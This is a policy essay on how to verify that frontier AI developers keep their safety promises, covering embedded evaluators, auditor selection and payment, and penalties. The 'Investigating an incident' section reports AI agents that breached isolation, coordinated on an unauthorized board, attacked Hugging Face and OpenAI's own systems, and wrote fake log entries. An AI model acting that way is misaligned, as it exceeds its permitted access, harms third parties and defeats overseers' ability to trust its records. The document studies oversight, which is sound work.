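At AAL-1, Alder's auditor might test the filter Alder hands over and have to assume that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineers who installed it and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor could rule out a second, secret log of failed tests only at AAL-4. A law that requires an "audit" without specifying a level will probably result in one near the bottom of the scale, since that is cheapest for everyone involved.

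AI companies change their models and the software around them constantly, so an audit finding can be out of date within days, a worse problem than in accounting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when any of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the fast-changing parts automatically.

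Deeper access creates a new problem, because the most important evidence may be impossible to publish. In the November study of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic removed passages containing some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

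This argument is reasonable, but it still requires the public to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on METR's word. Auditors can publish a redacted report and send the full one to the company's board and, where the law provides for it, to the regulator.

### Evaluators inside the company

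An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee, and can therefore see things as they happen. At Alder, a visiting auditor reads that the filter passed, but an embedded evaluator would have seen the nine failures.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave them the job of checking that the company follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is a little generous because, unlike banks, AI companies choose who checks them. Anthropic announced the first detailed terms on 15 October.

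| | The promise, September 2026 | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and "employee-like" | Six METR staff get company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Limits | Evaluators to examine training as well as finished models | No customer data or legally privileged material; model architecture off limits by default |
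| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control" | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them |

Most of the promise survived, and the right to publish is much stronger than what Jurkovic and colleagues had. Getting it apparently took some bargaining. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

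The most serious gap in the evaluators' access is model architecture, which affects whether anyone can read a model's reasoning and so catch it misbehaving. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so Anthropic still decides when an outsider needs to know. The embedded team is also walled off from the METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can point out the six evaluators' mistakes.

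Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest, and the others get less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

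OpenAI made a similar promise in September, but its terms are less clear. It told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. It was still finalizing contracts on 9 October. A week later it had not presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* in Tom's Hardware.

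By December, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the labs were doing good things but not providing the full employee-like access they had promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for embedded evaluators to be written into federal law. A legal requirement would matter more than any improvement in the terms of access, since a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

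An evaluator based inside an AI company still can't watch everything, and will depend on the company's own monitoring for most of what its AI agents do. Outside testers have found gaps in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Investigating an incident

Incidents produce evidence that routine checks don't, because the failure has already happened and investigators can work out how. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra are at METR and Greenblatt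 is at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what an individual agent did and its reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and usually got it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

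The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit they got nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They learned only then that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. A two-day investigation would have produced a thinner report with some of the story wrong.

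OpenAI also defined the scope. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about a period that ended on 13 July. This excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how good OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that date. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought this compromise probably mattered more than the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

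The day before agreeing to these terms, METR published its view of what such investigations need, including the ability to run the models involved and to analyse the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

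The 1,300 transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), too much for anyone to read, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents running on the same model had used the message board. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" about the reasoning in the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained fake entries that agents had written about their own actions. The fakes that the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but auditors of AI agents now have to consider that the agents may have altered the logs without the company's knowledge.

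Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another pressure. OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on the draft, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would feel this pressure much less.

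### Sampling, and the list to sample from

Suppose Alder did 10,000 training runs last year, and its framework forbids training on certain virus data. No evaluator can examine 10,000 runs. But if 1 percent of them broke the rule, the chance that a randomly chosen run is clean is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all clean is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So checking 300 runs at random finds at least one breach about 95 percent of the time. The total number of runs hardly matters, and checking 300 would find a breach nearly as often if Alder had done 100,000.

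This works only if the list of runs is complete. If Alder leaves the 100 offending runs off the list, the evaluator could check all of the other 9,900 and find nothing. If it leaves off half of them, the chance of finding a breach in a sample of 300 falls to about 78 percent. The chance is also about 78 percent if the list is complete but the evaluator recognises only half of the breaches she looks at. Random checks are good for learning about a company's habits but poor at finding a single bad event, which may be the worst thing the company does. If Alder broke the rule once, in one enormous secret run, 300 checks would find it about 3 percent of the time.

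A company's list of evidence can be incomplete even when the company is honest. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, but it missed a set of transcripts and so found only three of the four cases Anthropic eventually reported. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set, which contained the fourth case, in August while assembling material for METR, so METR's request improved the evidence before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

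An evaluator can test whether a list is complete by checking it against a separate record. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the agents' board, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Alder's evaluator could similarly pick random hours from the usage records for Alder's chips and check which listed run was using them. Ideally, those records would come from whoever rents Alder the chips, because a company that leaves a run off one of its own lists can also leave it off another.

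### Reports from insiders

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a list is incomplete. They can also describe things that no log contains, such as whether managers take the safety reports seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He blamed culture more than missing rules, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. This is one person's impression, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. His account is most useful for telling an investigator where to look.

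The law protects some of these people. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers' employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act. The protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the matter, but SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators or journalists as protected recipients. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It includes contractors, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

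A dispute at OpenAI shows why the choice of recipients matters. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

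The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies sharing any intellectual property. In an open letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by their account, Wang told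 an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment questions private. It may have had a good reason that it can't disclose. But the damage to outside evaluation doesn't depend much on who is right. If Korbak's description of the meeting is accurate, his former colleagues can't know which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, so the safest course is to say very little. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to embedding outside assessors, but those assessors will learn less from staff who are afraid to talk to them.

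SB 53 might not have protected the dismissed employees, at least if they were dismissed for contact with METR, because METR is a private body. A legislator could add accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Companies would fairly object that this lets any employee disclose trade secrets in the name of safety, so the protection would need to cover only evaluators bound by confidentiality and only information relevant to their work. The access agreement could also specify which subjects staff may discuss without permission, and require that before dismissing an employee over those conversations, the company give written reasons to both the employee and the evaluator.

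## Choosing and paying the organizations that check

An evaluator with excellent access can still do a poor job if a harsh report would cost it money. Under the Illinois law, Alder will choose and pay its own auditor in 2028. The fee can't depend on the result, but Alder can hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who fails Alder's filter may lose that contract, and Birch, which is also looking for an auditor, will hear about it. The White House Accord has the same weakness.

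In most outside auditing, including financial auditing, the audited party directly hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that works differently. They also ran the best available experiment on changing this arrangement.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants in addition to the government's inspections, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Under the scheme, each plant in the experiment had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant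 and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, and many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

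Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
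- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to make unannounced re-checks at some of the plants under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors there had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors put 73 percent of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where only 19 percent of the re-checks fell. An auditor who makes up a number will naturally choose one that passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely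 showed compliance.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So better auditors signing up for the new scheme can't explain the result. The same firms were more honest when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. Even then, they were not entirely honest, since 39 percent of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

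About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the board used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where plants risked severe penalties for a bad result.

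Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The board reformed its system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. These changes were part of what the study tested, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

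### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, but this is weaker evidence of that change's effect because all the auditors under the new rules got it at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checks do little if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still report whatever the plant likes. They also warn that two years is short, since the colleges might eventually begin colluding with the auditors.

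The most important difference between Gujarat and AI is probably that measurements in AI are noisier. Two competent people with the same instruments will get similar readings from the same chimney. But if Alder's filter really lets through five attempts in 1,000, an honest re-check of 1,000 attempts will still find nine or more about 7 percent of the time, and a more talented team may find far more. Paying evaluators to match the re-check could therefore punish honest ones, or teach them to copy the re-checkers' methods. It would be better to base the pay on facts a re-check can settle, such as whether the log includes every attempt and whether the filter in the test is the one Alder sells, than on whether five in 1,000 is safe enough, which is a judgement that no measurement can settle.

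Frontier AI also has far fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat, where between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in each year of the experiment. METR has agreed to put six people inside Anthropic. It lists about 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, so doing the same at four companies would take nearly all of them. Random assignment from a list of three evaluators would still help, because it would stop Alder from choosing. But each assignment would have to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for any setting in which auditors need time to learn about a client, as they surely would with an AI company.

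Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because a legislature can collect a fee from every company above a threshold and pay the evaluators out of it without settling any technical question about AI.

### Rating agencies, and auditors after Enron

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, mostly earn their fees from the borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of these agencies. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and one by investors. The grades differed more where the agency that borrowers paid plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams within one agency judged complicated bundles of debt. The team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.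 Since the agency already employed people who could judge the bundles more accurately, hiring more experts would not have fixed the problem, and it may not fix AI auditing either.

The United States reformed financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden its debts in accounts that its auditor approved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

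The audited company therefore still hires and pays its auditor, but someone now oversees the auditor. This is roughly equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks without the random assignment of auditors or payment from a central pool. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. California's register of AI auditors doesn't do so either, because developers still choose their own auditors.

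### Who could do the checking

Five types of organization could check frontier developers.

| Type | Who chooses it | Who pays | Expertise | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Strong if salaries and politics allow; can use secret information about weapons | Loses staff, money or access when politics change |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Can pay market salaries | Leniency, to attract clients |
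| Competing private regulators | The developer, which must sign up with one | The developer, perhaps with government payments | Can attract investment in new tests | Leniency, if the government can't spot a bad regulator |
| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) | Nobody, if the law makes membership compulsory | Its members | Staff borrowed from the companies | Rules and penalties that suit the largest members |
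| Grant-funded nonprofit | The developer, by invitation | Donors | Strong but scarce | Loses access, or depends on a few donors |

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government tester, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the Trump administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that excludes everyone who has worked for a frontier developer will have few qualified candidates, but hiring such people will raise questions about their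 loyalties.

A government institute has the large advantage of having no clients to please, but a minister can quickly shrink it. CAISI also seems unlikely to be able to examine every frontier developer in depth on $10 million a year. Re-checking a fifth of other evaluators' work would be much more realistic.

**Licensed verifiers.** Ball proposes a voluntary version of licensing in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes a similar exchange in California's SB 813, then a pending bill. The federal FRONTIER Act would also license independent verification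 organizations.

An optional scheme with a reward is easier to pass than a mandate. But developers would be buying legal protection, and would have a strong incentive to buy it from the least demanding authorized body. Thomas describes one remedy, in which all of a body's members lose their protection if one member's safety lapse leads the government to withdraw the body's authorization. This gives members a reason to avoid lax bodies, but it also makes withdrawal so drastic that a government might never do it, particularly if the members included two or three of the country's largest AI companies.

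**Competing regulators.** Hadfield, who developed her proposal with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would make the market compulsory. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she proposes that the government set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government would license several private regulators, and each would write its own tests and rules for achieving the outcome. Every developer would have to sign up with one of them and stay in good standing. The government would mostly oversee the regulators, and would suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

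The attraction is that regulators competing for business would invest in better and cheaper tests, which governments have been slow to develop. Hadfield accepts that they would also want to please their clients, but she thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, because a regulator that loses its licence loses all its business. She also says the scheme's integrity depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

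This ability is crucial. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by how often their clients' cars crash. Nobody can compare regulators by counting biological attacks, so a lax regulator could look as good as a strict one for years. Thomas objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to tell them apart, duplicating the regulators' work. He is right about catastrophic risks, although re-checking a sample would cost much less than repeating all the work.

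### Paying for vigilance

How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which regulators can be careful or careless. In its main example, being careful costs a regulator 1 unit and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless regulator catches none. Companies can see whether their regulator is careful, and many will behave safely only if it is. The government can spend 1.2 units per regulated company.

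If the government pays regulators a bounty only when they catch someone, they learn to be careless. A careful regulator's clients behave, so it catches nobody and its payoff is −1, compared with 0 for a careless regulator. Companies then act as though there were no regulation.

Bova and colleagues prefer what they call vigilant incentives. The government always pays the 1.2, except when it discovers that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Now a careful regulator earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while a careless one misses its clients' unsafe behaviour and ends up at 0. In general, the payment *g* has to satisfy

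*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of careless and careful regulators before the payment, and *p*ₗ is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Since *p*ₗ is zero here, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers, this scheme made many regulators careful, but not all. If companies start behaving safely whichever regulator is watching, a careless regulator earns the full 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so more regulators become careless until companies behave unsafely again.

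Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator deterred more dangerous behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were low, so they favour the market. However, they found that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, as it would be in the disasters that frontier AI laws address. For those cases, the best argument for a market is that a government regulator would be less competent in practice.

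The model leaves out the problem seen in Gujarat because it matches companies with regulators and doesn't let them shop for a lenient one, though Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more for a regulator likely to judge them favourably. It also assumes that the government can discover what a regulator missed. Still, the lesson about bounties is useful and agrees with the Gujarat design, which paid auditors for accuracy rather than for finding violations.

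### A FINRA for AI

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed giving this job to a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

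Under Hassabis's plan, the leading AI companies would fund the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, around 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. SiliconANGLE reported that the body would update its tests every quarter and that industry would supply most of the computing power and technical talent. If the tests uncovered major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

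Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. But the Accord that the companies signed in September didn't create one.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, had made a fuller case for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) in April. Every US brokerage must belong to FINRA, the industry's SRO, so none can gain by staying outside. FINRA has a $1.3 billion budget from industry fees, and it can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the business. Its minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Rival firms can agree on standards through FINRA without breaking competition law. Thomas would have Congress require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum,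 an existing industry group, and turn it into an SRO overseen by a new agency.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases and so has an interest in finding fault, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

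Under Hassabis's plan, the checking body would at first be funded by the companies it checks, which is FINRA's main weakness. Membership would also be voluntary at first, whereas FINRA's main strength is that membership is compulsory. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also raised the problem of voluntary membership, and asked for a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

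Even with compulsory membership, an AI SRO could depend heavily on a few large firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI SRO might have a dozen. Thomas is right that this would make members easier to watch. But he would also give each of them a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and each would supply a large share of the budget. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at very large firms such as JPMorgan Chase, and nearly all of an AI SRO's members would be very large.

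### Evaluators that live on grants

METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. METR has no legal powers, but it has obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

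Grants remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need companies to invite them back, and METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates. Critics also worry that some evaluators are too close to one company. Relying on a few donors is risky too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, received $22.7 million from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page. If such a funder changed its priorities, an evaluator could lose much of its staff within a year.

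Donors can also create something like a bounty if they give more after a scandal than after a quiet year, because the evaluator then has a slight reason to prefer scandals. Bova and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that a reputation system which rewards regulators for catching companies has the same flaw as paying them per catch. There is no sign that this incentive has distorted METR's work, and its reviews of Anthropic mostly agreed with the company's conclusions. But a government that relied on such bodies would want to give them steadier income.

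A small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for publicly available models. METR believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information.

### Dividing the work

The best design would probably use several of these organizations and give each the job it does best. To check Alder and Birch properly, a state could charge every large developer a fee in proportion to its revenue and pool the money. A public agency would keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one at random for each developer, and pay it a fixed amount for a three-year term. The list could include commercial firms, and METR if it was willing to take public money. A government institute would re-check a random fifth of each evaluator's findings without warning, and the agency would drop evaluators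 who missed things they should have caught.

Alder could still object to an evaluator on specific grounds, such as a contract with Birch, but it couldn't pick the replacement. The main practical difficulty is that the list of evaluators may be too short. If only two organizations are good enough, the agency can't credibly threaten to drop either. In the early years it would make sense to spend part of the pool on training evaluators. The scheme also relies on the agency being honest and competent, so it moves some of the risk of capture from the evaluators to the agency.

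### Rotating the people inside

Evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to think like its staff. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for auditors who visit three times a year, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. The worry is more serious for embedded evaluators, who work alongside the people they check.

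Bank and nuclear regulators have long rotated their on-site inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners inside the largest ones and has generally moved the examiner in charge after about five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and has traditionally limited them to seven years at one site. Both periods are long because a reactor or a large bank takes years to understand and changes slowly.

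An AI company changes much faster than a reactor. Much of what an evaluator learns about its training methods will be out of date in two years, so replacing her then wastes less knowledge. Two years therefore seems a reasonable limit. With six embedded staff, METR could replace two every eight months. Each would serve two years, and at least four would always have been there for eight months or more.

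Rotating evaluators between developers is harder in AI than in nuclear power in one respect, because nuclear plants don't compete by keeping their reactor designs from each other. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI knows Anthropic's secrets. She could spend six months or a year on public research in between. That would take her away from evaluations when few people are qualified to do them, but it would probably do less harm than developers refusing access because they fear leaks.

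Rotation also can't make up for a bad way of choosing auditors. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when Duflo and colleagues began their study, yet auditors were falsely reporting compliance in 29 percent of readings. A plant that lost its lenient auditor after three years could hire another lenient one.

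## Setting penalties and powers to stop a model

An evaluator who catches Alder selling a model with a failing filter can't make Alder fix it. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The main options are fines, orders to withdraw a model, exclusion from government contracts and lawsuits by victims.

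### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeds the gain. Suppose the company would gain $200 million by breaking its promise and releasing a model early, with a one in four chance of having to pay the penalty. The penalty then has to exceed $800 million ($200 million ÷ 0.25) to deter it. A $500 million fine would have an expected cost of only $125 million, leaving the company $75 million ahead on average.

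The chance of paying a penalty, *p*, is much lower than the chance that somebody notices the breach, because an evaluator has to find it, a prosecutor has to decide to sue, and a court has to agree. If each step has a 63 percent chance, the chance of all three is about one in four. Better evidence raises *p*, so it can deter a breach as a bigger fine would. If *p* rises to one half, a penalty just above $400 million is enough.

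Most companies also care about their reputation, their staff and obeying the law, so many would comply even if the penalty were smaller. The condition gives the penalty needed to make a company comply when it doesn't care about these things, or has persuaded itself that its rivals don't.

A fine cannot meet this condition when the necessary amount exceeds what the company owns. If the chance of paying were one in 100, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, which a young company might not have. Raising a fine beyond everything a company owns does not add deterrence, a problem the law professor John Coffee called the "deterrence trap" in 1981.

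Harms larger than a company's value cause a similar problem. Suppose Alder is worth $50 billion, and releasing its model creates a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but Alder's shareholders can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is only $50 million. They would reject a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. The penalty would also come only after the disaster.

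Most penalties should be for breaches that occur before any harm, such as skipping a test or falsifying a log. These are more common and easier to prove than a disaster, and a company can survive the fine. Legislators can also penalise individuals, who have more to lose than a shareholder in a bankrupt company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison for those who knowingly certify false ones. Anthropic (2026) proposes a milder version in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Each developer would name the officer accountable for its safety framework and certify every year that it had complied, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

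### Escalating in steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most, is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. They propose that the regulator start at the bottom, move up if the company doesn't respond, and move back down when it does.

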